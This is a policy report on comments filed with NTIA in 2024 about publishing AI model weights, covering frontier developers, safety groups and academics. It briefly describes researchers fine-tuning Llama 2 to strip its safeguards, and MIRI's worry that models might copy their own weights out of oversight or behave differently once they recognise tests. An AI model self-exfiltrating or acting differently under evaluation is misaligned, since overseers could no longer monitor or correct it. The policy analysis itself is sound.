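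Trivedi and Meysenburg wanted common duties for all foundation models, however open, with meaningful transparency and accountability as the minimum. They argued that rules should not have to wait for experts to agree on a definition of "open." Chilson and Whitehair also thought the line between open and closed was arbitrary, but they wanted little regulation of either.

Common duties could also hurt the small developers that the Open Technology Institute hoped to help. Stability AI gave the example of an early version of the European Union's AI Act, which would have required testing, record-keeping and registration even for a model fine-tuned by an independent researcher, who could not have complied as a large company could. European lawmakers later exempted many open-source developers from part of the law. A common baseline would therefore have to be light, or vary with the developer's resources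 or the risk. Public Knowledge emphasized flexibility, so that the government could adjust the rules as it learned more.

The filers also disagreed about using licenses to restrict how models are used. Stability AI forbade unlawful and misleading uses in the licenses for its most capable models, and Hugging Face listed such terms among the popular ways of limiting misuse. GitHub admired the intention but thought the terms were ambiguous, hard to enforce and likely to conflict with one another. It added that they do not deter malicious users but make a model harder for everyone else to share and build on. GitHub wanted the government to support the Open Source Initiative's effort to define open-source AI, which was the subject of the Initiative's letter to NTIA.

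## Frontier developers: Meta, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

In their comments, the frontier developers Meta (2024), OpenAI (2024), Google (*Response to Request for Comment*, 2024) and Microsoft (2024) did not ask the government to ban the publication of weights, nor did they argue that developers should publish every model. They differed over how dangerous publishing weights might become and how a developer should decide whether to publish them.

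| Company | Main requests to the government | Before release | Products in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Minimize restrictions; fund common standards for testing | Assess risks case by case; give some advanced models to researchers first | Llama 2, with public weights |
| OpenAI | Keep policy flexible; help develop better risk tests | Test very costly models for catastrophic risk, open or closed | ChatGPT and an API; some open models, such as Whisper |
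| Google | Help set thresholds for dangerous capabilities; be cautious about restrictions until then | Hold open models to a higher standard; consider offering the most capable as a service first | Gemini (closed) and the smaller Gemma (open) |
| Microsoft | Define terms precisely; rely mainly on voluntary standards and federal purchasing | Assess what wide availability adds to the risk; consider releasing in phases | OpenAI's models through its cloud; small models such as Phi-2 |

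### How much to restrict

Meta defended openness most strongly. Its first recommendation was to minimize restrictions on open models. It also wanted a federal AI law to spare companies conflicting state rules, and more money for the US AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department that was developing tests for AI models. But it did not want binding duties yet. It thought requiring particular tests would be premature while researchers still disagreed about how to measure the risks.

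Meta compared the risks of open models with those of older technology and closed models. It used the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords or installing malicious software. A language model can write such emails, but criminals already wrote them without one, and the emails do no harm until somebody acts on them. Meta concluded that it was better to invest in defenses such as multifactor authentication, which work no matter how the attacker wrote the email, than to restrict access to models. It also pointed out that insiders can steal a closed model's weights and users can get around its safeguards.

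Both comparisons have limits. Phishing is a favorable example for Meta because good defenses against it already exist, which is less true of biological weapons. A thief may also keep stolen weights secret, so theft may not spread them as widely as publication, which lets anyone download them.

Meta conceded that it knew of no way to regain control of published weights from determined, well-resourced users, and that safety problems can be harder to fix in open models. It still thought openness made models safer overall because more people look for flaws. For example, researchers tricked Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 2 into remembering false information, and Meta used their findings to make BlenderBot 3 more resistant, though this did not fix existing copies of BlenderBot 2.

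Meta also argued that closing weights would achieve little because open models were catching up. Its evidence was that Llama 2 had outperformed GPT-3 on many tests. OpenAI created GPT-3 in 2020 and Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, so the example is compatible with open models lagging closed ones by up to three years. When NTIA asked for an estimate of the lag, Meta replied that a general one was impossible.

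Google was more cautious about future models. It agreed that the benefits of many open models still clearly exceeded the risks, but expected a class of models so capable that there should be a "strong presumption" against publishing their weights. It said abilities such as deception, cyberattacks and self-replication could put a model in this class. Google also warned that risks could add up in ways no single developer would notice, for instance when users connect several open models to one another.

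Much of Google's comment was about degrees of access, from models a developer keeps entirely to itself to models published with their code and sometimes their training data. Google suggested that guidelines might require developers of the most capable models to offer them through a service for an extended period, without major safety incidents, before publishing the weights.

Such a trial period would give a developer time to discover unexpected abilities and common kinds of misuse. The developer would learn less about what happens once people can remove the safeguards, because API users would have had to work around them. A trial without problems is therefore useful but insufficient evidence that publishing the weights is safe.

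Google did not ask the government to impose this presumption immediately. In a footnote, it urged the Commerce Department to be cautious about restricting releases until government, industry and civil society had more precise definitions. It wanted officials to help decide which capabilities were too dangerous, especially for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For frontier models, Google preferred thresholds based on what a model can do, perhaps supplemented by narrow ones based on computing power.

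Microsoft advised NTIA to avoid "open" as a standalone term and instead name the feature that creates the risk. If the concern is that people can alter a model, for example, a rule could cover models that users can modify or fine-tune. If the concern is how many people have it, a developer could release it in phases and watch for problems while it still has few users. Microsoft also reasoned that wide distribution may add no meaningful risk if a model offers nothing more dangerous than what is already on the internet.

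Microsoft made an exception for the gravest dangers. A model that could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction might cause so much harm that it would warrant the same government response no matter how few people had it. Microsoft suggested that regulators could then require a license for the model or for the computing environment that runs it, or restrict the model's export. These were the most forceful government measures that any of the four companies raised, and they would apply to closed models too.

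US export rules treat technology as "published" only if it is publicly available without limits on its distribution. Microsoft also feared that models whose licenses forbid harmful uses might fail this test and become subject to future controls, while models released without conditions would pass. Llama 2 and Gemma both came with use restrictions, so controls based on this test could have discouraged a precaution that Meta and Google were already taking.

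### Testing before release

OpenAI distinguished most clearly between developers who should test for catastrophic risk and those who need not. It proposed that anyone spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build a highly capable model, open or closed, should assess the risk and, if it was high, reduce it before release. OpenAI thought cheaper models were much less likely to pose such a risk, and that testing them could take up a substantial part of a small developer's budget.

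The threshold was high enough that even GPT-4 might have fallen below it, since Stability AI's comment put the cost of training that model at $100 million. A threshold based on cost also becomes less reliable as training gets cheaper. Microsoft noted that Phi-2 could outperform much larger models and that better training data was reducing the resources needed for training. Meta warned that a small model could be dangerous and rejected computing power as a lasting measure of risk. Google thought a small specialized model might be riskier in its own field than a large general one.

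OpenAI's own tests followed its Preparedness Framework, a policy that rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas:

- cybersecurity;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- persuasion of individuals;
- autonomous operation.

The company promised not to deploy a model rated high or critical unless safeguards brought the risk down to medium. The same rule affects open and closed models differently, because a filter on users' requests can lower the risk of a model behind an API but not of one whose weights are public. A high-risk model might therefore qualify for release through an API but not for release of its weights.

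OpenAI wrote that if a future model proved severely dangerous, strengthening society's defenses might be the way to make publishing it safer. Companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences, and public health agencies could get better at spotting new diseases. A developer could also give operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure early access to a model, much as security researchers privately report a flaw before making it public. OpenAI considered these preparations necessary in any case, because it expected the abilities of the best closed models to spread eventually.

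OpenAI and Google both wanted the tests for open models to include deliberate attempts to make them behave worse. Before releasing Gemma, Google fine-tuned the model to behave as badly as possible, to estimate the most harm a user might do with it, including in cyberattacks and weapons development. The company reported no concerning results. It had held Gemma to a higher standard than its closed models because it would have fewer ways to intervene after release.

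Gemma was a fairly easy case, though. Its two versions had 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, which put them below NTIA's minimum size.

Meta reported that more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, tried to provoke harmful answers from Llama 2, and that separate tests looked at whether the model could help produce weapons. But Meta did not want the government to require this kind of testing for every foundation model, because it is expensive and limited by what the testers know.

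Meta had also held some models back. It gave only a small group of researchers access to Audiobox, which generates speech and other sounds, because people might use it to imitate someone's voice. It decided not to publish a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. Meta also cited estimates that training a next-generation language model would cost more than $1 billion within a few years, and acknowledged that giving such a model away might not make business sense.

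### OpenAI and the state-linked hackers

OpenAI's best evidence for keeping its flagship models closed came from an investigation into misuse of its services. In February 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the company had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups. Two had links to China, and the others to Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft shared information and worked with OpenAI on the investigation.

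OpenAI told NTIA that the groups had used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to assist their cyber operations. It argued that it could not have stopped them if the weights had been public, because they could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company.

The hackers mostly used the models for routine work. They looked up public information, translated text, searched for errors in code and ran basic coding tasks, according to OpenAI. One of the Chinese groups, which Microsoft calls Charcoal Typhoon, researched companies and cybersecurity tools. OpenAI concluded that its models gave hackers only limited help. SecureWorld (2024), a cybersecurity publication, reported that the models added little to existing tools, although OpenAI and Microsoft both saw a growing threat.

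The case shows that a company running a service can sometimes link suspicious activity to a known group and cut off its access. Meta accepted that an API lets a provider check outputs and vet users, but said these safeguards depend on the provider noticing the abuse.

The harm OpenAI prevented is much harder to estimate. The models had given the hackers little help, and closing an account does not stop a hacking campaign. The groups could have opened new accounts under other names or switched to an open model. OpenAI also could not count the hackers it had failed to detect. Microsoft contributed information to the investigation, and a smaller provider might not have a partner that tracks state-linked hackers.

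NTIA drew a different lesson from the case, observing in its report that the groups had used closed models, which suggested that adversaries might do so even when open ones were available. This counts against the view that keeping weights private prevents adversaries from using a model, but it does not contradict OpenAI's narrower claim that it could find and remove such users.

Their choice is also weak evidence about what hackers generally prefer, because OpenAI could observe only its own users and would not have seen any group that relied on an open model. The effect of publishing GPT-4's weights would have depended on why the hackers used it. If they used it because it was better than the open models of the time, publication would have given them the better model without the supervision. If they used it because a website is easier than running a model themselves, publication might have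 changed little. NTIA did not establish which explanation was right.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes two operations that appeared to originate in China, one connected with surveillance and the other producing anti-American articles in Spanish. The people involved had used, or tried to use, models from OpenAI and another American laboratory. OpenAI wrote that its tools had helped it detect and disrupt some of the activity. A provider sees only part of the evidence when people divide their work among several models, and it may see no evidence of work done on a privately run model.

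### Commercial interests

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA to be wary of general claims about the dangers of open models. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary of its comment, the firm was especially suspicious of AI companies trying to protect themselves from competition. Andreessen Horowitz had its own interest in the matter as an investor in Mistral.

The companies' businesses explain a good deal about their positions. Meta made its money from advertising, so it could give Llama 2 away without losing its main source of income, and it benefited when outside developers improved the model. OpenAI sold access to its models and emphasized what it could do by controlling that access. It acknowledged the connection by quoting its 2020 explanation that selling GPT-3 through an API would help pay for its research and make misuse easier to deal with.

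Google sold access to Gemini and published the smaller Gemma models, and its comment allowed for both approaches. It also suggested a trial period behind an API, which would have added little work for Google because it already ran such a service, while a small laboratory would have had to build one. Microsoft also had a stake in both kinds of model, since it was OpenAI's main investor, offered Llama 2 through its Azure cloud and owned GitHub.

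Companies selling closed models did not ask the government to restrict open ones, though a simple theory of self-interest would also predict that they would. OpenAI wanted to exempt cheaper models from catastrophic-risk testing, which would have helped many start-ups, and Google warned against premature restrictions. One could argue that OpenAI was still acting in its own interest, because cheap models did not threaten its flagship products and its proposed tests would have applied to an expensive open model from Meta. But OpenAI would have had to run the same tests on its own models. The theory is hard to test if it can explain both a request for restrictions and the absence of one.

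Self-interest may better explain what the companies agreed on. Google wanted responsibility for misuse to fall mainly on whoever was closest to a product's end use, usually the business that deployed the model. Meta also wanted policy to focus on end uses, and Microsoft thought companies using AI for high-risk purposes were among those best able to bear the burden. All three developed models that other businesses built on, so they stood to benefit from such a rule whether or not they published their weights. There is also a good argument for the rule, which is that the developer often cannot know what a customer will do with a model.

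### What the companies released later

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, whose full weights it had published in 2019 after a staged release. OpenAI's testing resembled what it had recommended to NTIA. It fine-tuned the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and concluded that even the altered versions did not reach the "high" level in its Preparedness Framework. Two days later, OpenAI launched its flagship model, GPT-5, without publishing the weights.

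Meta continued to publish large models, releasing Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, in July 2024, a week before NTIA's report came out, and the first Llama 4 models in April 2025. That July, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source as AI approached superintelligence, meaning abilities beyond those of humans. This was a change of emphasis from Meta's comment to NTIA, although the company had already written there that some models should stay closed.

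Google released Gemma 3, an open-weight model with up to 27 billion parameters, in March 2025, but continued to offer its more capable Gemini models only as a service. Microsoft published the weights of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, in January 2025. Both open models exceeded NTIA's minimum size, unlike the smaller Gemma and Phi models of early 2024.

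## Safety and security groups: test or restrict the most capable models

Some safety and security groups supported Google's suggestion that developers offer their most capable models as a service before publishing the weights. Several of the groups also wanted the government to be ready to stop a release. The Center for AI Policy, the most direct of these groups, wanted high-risk weights kept private and asked for better forecasts of when highly capable AI might arrive.

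However, few of the groups objected to the open models of 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. But in its *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), it judged that current systems were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it favored making them more open so that outside researchers could study them. It wanted to set a precedent that developers of later models should publish the weights only if they can be confident that this will not cause significant harm.

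Biosecurity specialists took a similar position in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). They advised the government to prepare narrow export controls on models that could help someone start a pandemic, but not to impose them yet.

Other groups had mixed views. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, wanted the government to label some models "high-risk" or "unacceptable-risk" based on test results. It also feared that overly strict rules would leave the market to a few firms, according to the Open Source Initiative's summary. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, thought downloadable weights might spread power more widely in the AI industry, but wanted more research on who could use them in practice. RAND also saw both benefits and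 risks in open weights. The Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, pointed out that "open" systems offer very different degrees of access, with different benefits and risks.

### The argument from irreversibility

One reason for caution is that nobody fully knows what a new model can do. According to MIRI, no method can reliably predict a model's abilities before training or rule out dangerous ones afterwards. Users keep finding ways to get more out of existing models, such as better prompts, fine-tuning, or software that lets a model use tools. When anyone can experiment with the weights, somebody may discover an ability that the developer's tests missed.

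The developer's safeguards will not reliably contain such an ability, because users can remove them cheaply. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described an experiment in which MIT researchers spent $200 on computing to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The altered model answered virology questions even when the prompt said that the user planned to release a biological weapon. Users can also add knowledge to a model. Another team trained the small open model Mistral 7B on all the open-access material in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and reported that the result, BioMistral, outperformed existing open medical models and could compete with closed ones.

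The developer also cannot take the weights back after releasing them. MIRI described two lines of research that might eventually change this. One is to build models that run only on particular hardware, so that leaked weights would be useless elsewhere, but a model that runs only on its developer's machines would not really be open. The other is to train "self-destructing" models, which are especially hard to fine-tune for specified dangerous tasks. This could make some models safe to publish, but not those that already have dangerous abilities before fine-tuning.

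According to this argument, developers who are unsure whether a model is dangerous should wait to publish it. They can still release it later if it proves harmless, but they cannot undo a release.

MIRI extended this argument to dangers that do not require a malicious user. It feared that future models might "self-exfiltrate," or copy their own weights to a place where nobody could monitor them, though it did not think current models were likely to be capable of this. A large developer might learn to contain such a model, but publishing the weights would also give it to smaller or more careless organizations. MIRI also worried that tests would become less reliable as models learned to recognize them and behave differently, and cited an early sign of this in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

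Withers was more concerned about hostile governments. Sophisticated hacking requires knowledge that is mostly missing from public training data, such as detailed records of how people developed earlier attacks. A state with its own records could fine-tune an open model on them. The original developer would find it hard to test for this danger without the same data. Withers wanted the US government to check regularly whether adversaries held such data.

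Withers also noted that the effect of publishing a particular model fades as more capable ones appear. This is true of any commercial or military advantage the model gives, but it is less reassuring about biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make one can still do so after it becomes obsolete.

### What a mistaken delay costs

The argument for waiting holds only if wrongly delaying a model does much less harm than wrongly releasing one. Some supporters of open weights thought restrictions would do great harm. Databricks told NTIA that the biggest risks it saw would come from prohibiting wide availability, which would harm productivity, science, competition and transparency. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, predicted that restrictions would slow innovation and make the United States less competitive without effectively reducing the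 risks. It compared the restrictions to past attempts to control encryption.

A simple formula helps to show where the two sides disagree. Suppose that delaying a model's release costs society *b* per month in lost benefits and lasts *d* months. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *q* the probability that the delay reveals the danger if there is one, and *H* the harm that publication would add. Delay is then worthwhile if

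*p* × *q* × *H* > *b* × *d*

The cautious groups emphasized *H*. If the possible harm is a pandemic, even a small probability can justify waiting several months. Databricks and its allies thought that *b* was large, and that *p* or *H* was small. *H* includes only the harm that publication adds, so it may be small even for a terrible attack if the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. The formula also leaves out one benefit of waiting, the time it gives society to improve its defenses, as OpenAI had proposed.

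MIRI argued that existing tests covered only an extremely small part of what models might do, and that there was no rigorous way to weigh the costs and benefits of publishing weights. If so, delaying publication might never produce the confidence that MIRI required, and the delay could become a permanent ban. MIRI accepted that outcome for sufficiently powerful models. It thought such a ban followed from the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require stronger security as models become more dangerous.

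A permanent ban on releasing a model has to be justified by the size and probability of the harm, because the irreversibility of release is not enough. The argument from irreversibility was that a harmless model held back by mistake can still be released later, which a permanent ban prevents.

Some harms of a temporary delay are also hard to reverse. A start-up that fails because it cannot afford a good model does not come back when one becomes available. According to the Open Source Initiative, The Future Society warned that a lack of competition could weaken efforts to make AI transparent and safe, and make it harder to collect evidence for policy. Delay also holds up safety research by outsiders, which MIRI itself considered an important benefit of open weights.

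These objections are strongest against broad restrictions, which would also delay safe models and so deprive society of their benefits without making it safer. If a rule held back only a few of the most capable models for six months, start-ups and researchers could still use every model already published. Many commenters who supported openness were willing to keep the most advanced models closed at first, according to Dean Ball's analysis of the docket. The argument that a release cannot be undone is therefore fairly convincing for short delays to a few models, but much less so for long delays to many.

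### The proposed restrictions

The groups proposed several ways to decide which models to hold back and what to do with them. The table shows the main proposals and the open models each might have affected in early 2024.

| Measure | Who raised it | Likely effect on open models in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | MIRI, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, The Future Society | More testing, but no language model was known to be dangerous enough to hold back |
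| Computing threshold | MIRI, as a temporary measure for sharing safety information | None at the order's level of 10^26 operations |
| Staged release | Anthony Barrett, a researcher on AI risk | A trial period for any new foundation model before its weights become public |
| Structured access | Transformative Futures Institute, RAND, MIRI | Controlled access instead of a download for whichever models a rule covered |
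| Export controls | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | None immediately |
| Release according to China's progress | Withers | Probably none of Llama 2's standard |

MIRI described a test in which a person tries to use a model for a dangerous task, such as developing a biological weapon, with every feasible enhancement. If the tester fails, and has good reason to think the model was performing at its best, the weights may be safe to publish as far as misuse is concerned. MIRI wanted outside evaluators to take part, and it wanted developers to show that the practice tasks in their tests measured the dangerous abilities and that the tests covered every way the model could cause unacceptable harm.

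The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked for a narrower set of government tests. These would measure whether a model made it easier to recreate dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or to create new ones that could start a pandemic. The center accepted that the language models of the time did not seem to give substantial help in planning biological attacks, but it thought the government should plan for models that would.

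The computing power used to train a model is much easier to measure than the danger the model poses. MIRI thought the executive order's threshold of 10^26 training operations was adequate for deciding which developers should share safety information. No open-weight model known at the time had reached it. Even Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released that July, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, or 38% of the threshold.

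MIRI did not expect the threshold to stay adequate. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that required 10^26 operations in early 2024 would require only an eighth as many two years later, well below the threshold. MIRI therefore wanted a regulator that could lower the threshold quickly and would base it on forecasts. NTIA noted that cheaper training might be a reason to cover fewer models, because broad requirements could become unworkable.

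**Staged release.** Barrett's proposal resembled Google's trial period, but it applied to any foundation model whose developer planned to publish the weights. It also required the developer to be confident of managing the remaining risks. The proposal would have ruled out a sudden public release like that of Mixtral 8x7B. The trial would have to be long enough to be informative. NTIA cited research by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who found that substantial study of a model's social and technical effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

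**Structured access.** The Transformative Futures Institute, a research nonprofit, recommended offering models to many users through an API. MIRI suggested that the government pay for controlled access to the internal workings of powerful models for researchers who need more than a model's answers. The government could do this through the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers computing power and other tools.

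Structured access is expensive for small developers. CSET told NTIA that academic laboratories had built most of the AI tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules, and had usually published the weights. Many of these laboratories lack the time, money and equipment to run an API. A rule requiring one could stop them from sharing their tools at all, unless someone else paid for the service.

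**Export controls.** US export controls can cover technical information shared inside the country as well as goods sent abroad, and the government has occasionally used them to stop people from publishing software or computer files. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought the Commerce Department could conceivably use this power to keep dangerous weights off public websites. It advised officials to first decide which abilities would justify a control and check whether similar models were available from places the United States could not regulate.

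The center admitted that the precedents were controversial. It called earlier attempts to control open software a cautionary tale, and agreed with the joint letter to Secretary Raimondo that open models have significant benefits. International rules would also need revision. The Australia Group, an arrangement through which countries coordinate export controls to prevent the spread of biological weapons, exempts software "in the public domain," so a developer could put weights outside these rules by publishing them.

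Withers was concerned about another set of export controls, those on advanced chips. The United States restricts sales of these chips to China partly to limit the AI models that Chinese laboratories can train. If an American developer publishes a powerful model, those laboratories can download a model they might have been unable to train themselves. Withers suggested encouraging the release of models that were about as good as China's or slightly better, and discouraging the release of the most advanced ones. Foreign users might then depend on American models without getting the most advanced ones. Leading Chinese laboratories already had models comparable to Meta's Llama, so this policy would probably not have discouraged the release of Llama 2. Withers presented it as an option only while the American lead lasted.

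**Permits and liability.** MIRI wanted public authorities to audit developers and prevent releases that were against the public interest. This resembles licensing, although MIRI did not propose a specific license. The month after comments closed, the Center for AI Policy published a model law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have required permits for the most dangerous systems and made their developers liable for certain harms. A permit requirement can prevent a dangerous release, while liability gives developers a financial reason to be careful, though a weaker one if the damage is greater than they could pay for.

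### Evo and the size threshold

Evo, a biological design tool that researchers released in February 2024, best illustrates how hard it was to decide which models to cover. It works with DNA much as a language model works with text, and can propose new DNA, RNA and proteins. For safety, its developers excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes plants, animals and humans) from the training data before publishing the weights.

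The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month later, somebody had fine-tuned Evo on data about adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. The center knew of no technical obstacle to adding the rest of the missing data, if available, at a fraction of the cost of training Evo. It concluded that a developer's decision not to give a model dangerous abilities is "far from final" when the weights are public.

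The adaptation was not dangerous. Adeno-associated viruses are not known to cause disease, and doctors use modified versions to deliver gene therapies. The new data also covered only the viruses' protein shells. The episode is good evidence that users can quickly reverse a developer's choice of training data, but it does not show that Evo could help anyone make a weapon.

Evo is also good evidence against relying on a model's size. It has 7 billion parameters, too few to count as a dual-use foundation model under Biden's order. Its training probably also fell below the order's separate reporting threshold for biological models, which was 10^23 operations. Evo's developers trained it on about 300 billion letters of DNA. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each letter), this would have taken about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, or roughly an eighth of the threshold.

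Lowering the size threshold would not solve the problem. A minimum of 7 billion parameters would have covered Evo, but it would also have covered general language models such as Mistral 7B and missed a specialized biological model with 6 billion. Size is also becoming a poorer guide to capability, even within the same family of models. NTIA cited a comparison in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, released nine months earlier. A threshold of 10 billion would have covered only the weaker model.

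A rule based on dangerous abilities would avoid these errors, but officials would have had little evidence for writing one in 2024. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security knew of no published study of how much tools like Evo could help someone design a biological weapon. It expected these tools to become larger and more capable, and wanted its recommendations to cover broad biological tools as well as the leading language models.

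Another possibility is to restrict access to the most dangerous biological data. The people who adapted Evo needed information that its developers had left out, so restrictions could make similar adaptations harder for a model of any size. They would do little about data that is already public, and they could slow work on vaccines and treatments.

### Requests since the inquiry

The Center for AI Policy continued to press for testing after President Trump took office in 2025. It proposed five changes to draft federal guidance on preventing the misuse of dual-use foundation models and sent suggestions for the administration's AI Action Plan. It also urged the White House budget office to support testing of AI systems the government buys. Such purchasing rules can encourage developers to test their models, but they do not stop anyone from publishing weights.

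Some of the groups most worried about losing control of AI have called for limits on developing it, not just on releasing weights. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Berkeley institute, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for an international ban on building superintelligent AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Such a ban would apply to developers of both open and closed models, before they had any weights to publish.

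## Academics: measure the added risk before restricting

Several academics told NTIA that it could not yet decide whether to restrict open weights, because few people had tried to measure how much danger they added. They wanted the government to find out before it imposed substantial requirements on developers. A second, overlapping group of experts was more willing to accept short delays while developers and outsiders ran tests.

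### The two filings

Twenty-one people, many of them at Stanford or Princeton, signed the Stanford HAI filing, including Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. They wanted officials to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add compared with closed models or existing technologies such as search engines. A chatbot that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little danger if anyone can find the same description in an encyclopedia.

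After reviewing earlier studies, the signatories concluded that NTIA had too little evidence to make a decisive recommendation on the risks. They made an exception for child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, but thought that even these might be best addressed downstream of the weights. They asked the government to fund research on the risks of open and closed models, and to assess marginal risk when it buys AI systems. They also suggested that it consider requiring developers to disclose more.

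The signatories favored openness. They wanted regulation to broaden access to safe models and feared that making developers liable for other people's use of their weights would discourage publication. They cited a 2023 transparency index in which developers of open models outscored closed developers on 9 of 13 major dimensions. They also argued that open models could reduce "algorithmic monoculture," in which many products depend on one model and share its flaws, but conceded that most developers build on the same few open models. Two signatories, Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, led organizations that were campaigning for open models.

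The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Open Foundation AI* (2024) were more cautious. Three of the group's 23 signatories, including Bommasani, also signed the Stanford filing. Others, such as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, came from organizations more worried about advanced AI.

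The group recommended a policy bias toward openness, combined with "precautionary friction," meaning small delays and tests in proportion to the risk of a release, instead of broad restrictions. It wanted the government to try out staged release and structured access in voluntary pilot programs, and to require developers in such arrangements to give testers the information they need. It also proposed a shared database of flaws in AI systems, like the cybersecurity industry's database for software, so that one developer's discovery could help others with similar models.

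The AI Policy and Governance Working Group also explained why arguments about thresholds often go wrong. A threshold has four parts: what officials care about, a way of measuring it, a value, and the action that follows when a model exceeds that value. Biden's order used computing power as a sign of advanced capability, measured it in operations, set the value at 10^26 and required developers to report to the government. People can agree on one part and disagree on the others. A value reasonable for requiring a report may be far too low for forbidding a release.

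The two groups mainly differed over what to do while evidence was missing. The Stanford signatories wanted substantial evidence before the government imposed substantial requirements, while the Working Group thought some well-defined risks might justify a delay before that evidence was available. In an endnote to its report, NTIA mistakenly credits the Working Group with a passage on marginal risk that comes from the Stanford filing.

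### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had published the method behind the Stanford filing a month earlier, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They adapted it from threat modeling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. An assessor considers one kind of misuse at a time, because a category such as "cybersecurity risk" covers several threats with different defenses.

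One of their examples was the use of AI to search software automatically for vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker in. They went through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws. They also had a natural advantage, since an attacker needs one flaw that works and a defender has to deal with all of them.
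3. Establish the defenses that exist without open models. Companies can search their own software first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and arrange their protections in layers so that one flaw is not enough.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and his co-authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully used open models for this purpose. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because searching for flaws is often legitimate and a provider may not be able to tell an attacker from a security researcher.
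5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Researchers had already used language models to improve a popular program for testing software, and defenders usually have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would continue to have the better tools and would invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense.

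Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. Later readers can use the sixth step to see which changes would overturn that conclusion.

They then applied the method to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Some, for instance, had not considered what people could do with existing technology or how defenses would adapt. According to the Stanford filing, the complete one was a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material by David Thiel and colleagues.

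An incomplete study shows neither that open weights increase a risk nor that they are safe. Kapoor and his co-authors said as much, noting that the six studies were not necessarily flawed. The consequence for policy depends on who has the burden of proof. Someone who thinks the government must justify a restriction will read the result as a reason not to restrict developers. MIRI thought developers should justify releasing powerful models, so it could accept the same result and still want the weights kept private.

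The researchers also acknowledged that their method covers only risks that somebody has thought of, and that it leaves out a model's benefits and the downsides of not releasing it. The method alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a model should be released. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems take over from humans, which were among MIRI's main concerns.

Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for organizations with a stake in the answer, including Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face. But their method did not always favor open models. They found a considerable marginal risk in the other example they worked through in full, intimate images altered without consent.

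### NTIA's three conditions

NTIA adopted the idea of marginal risk and made it stricter. In its report, a risk counted as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. The risk is greater when the weights of a dual-use foundation model are widely available than when they are not.
2. The risk is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technologies and for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
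3. Models whose weights become available in the future would add to the risk from weights already released.

The third condition mattered most for proposals to restrict weights, because a restriction works best on models that nobody has downloaded yet.

The difference from the academics' version is easier to see with numbers. Let *R* be the harm per year from some kind of misuse if a developer publishes a new model. Let *C* be the harm if the developer offers it only as a closed service, *T* the harm already possible with other technology and smaller models, and *W* the harm already possible with published weights. A risk that has to meet all three conditions is then

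*m* = *R* − max(*C*, *T*, *W*)

Suppose *R* is 12 incidents, *C* is 9, *T* is 5 and *W* is 11. The new model adds 7 incidents compared with other technology and 3 compared with a closed release, but only 1 by NTIA's standard. Kapoor and colleagues allowed several baselines, so an assessor using their method could report any of these figures, as long as the baseline was clear.

NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits, which is fair. Once many good open models exist, one more may add little benefit. If a developer argues that a new model adds almost no danger because similar ones are available, that is also a reason to think little would be lost by withholding it.

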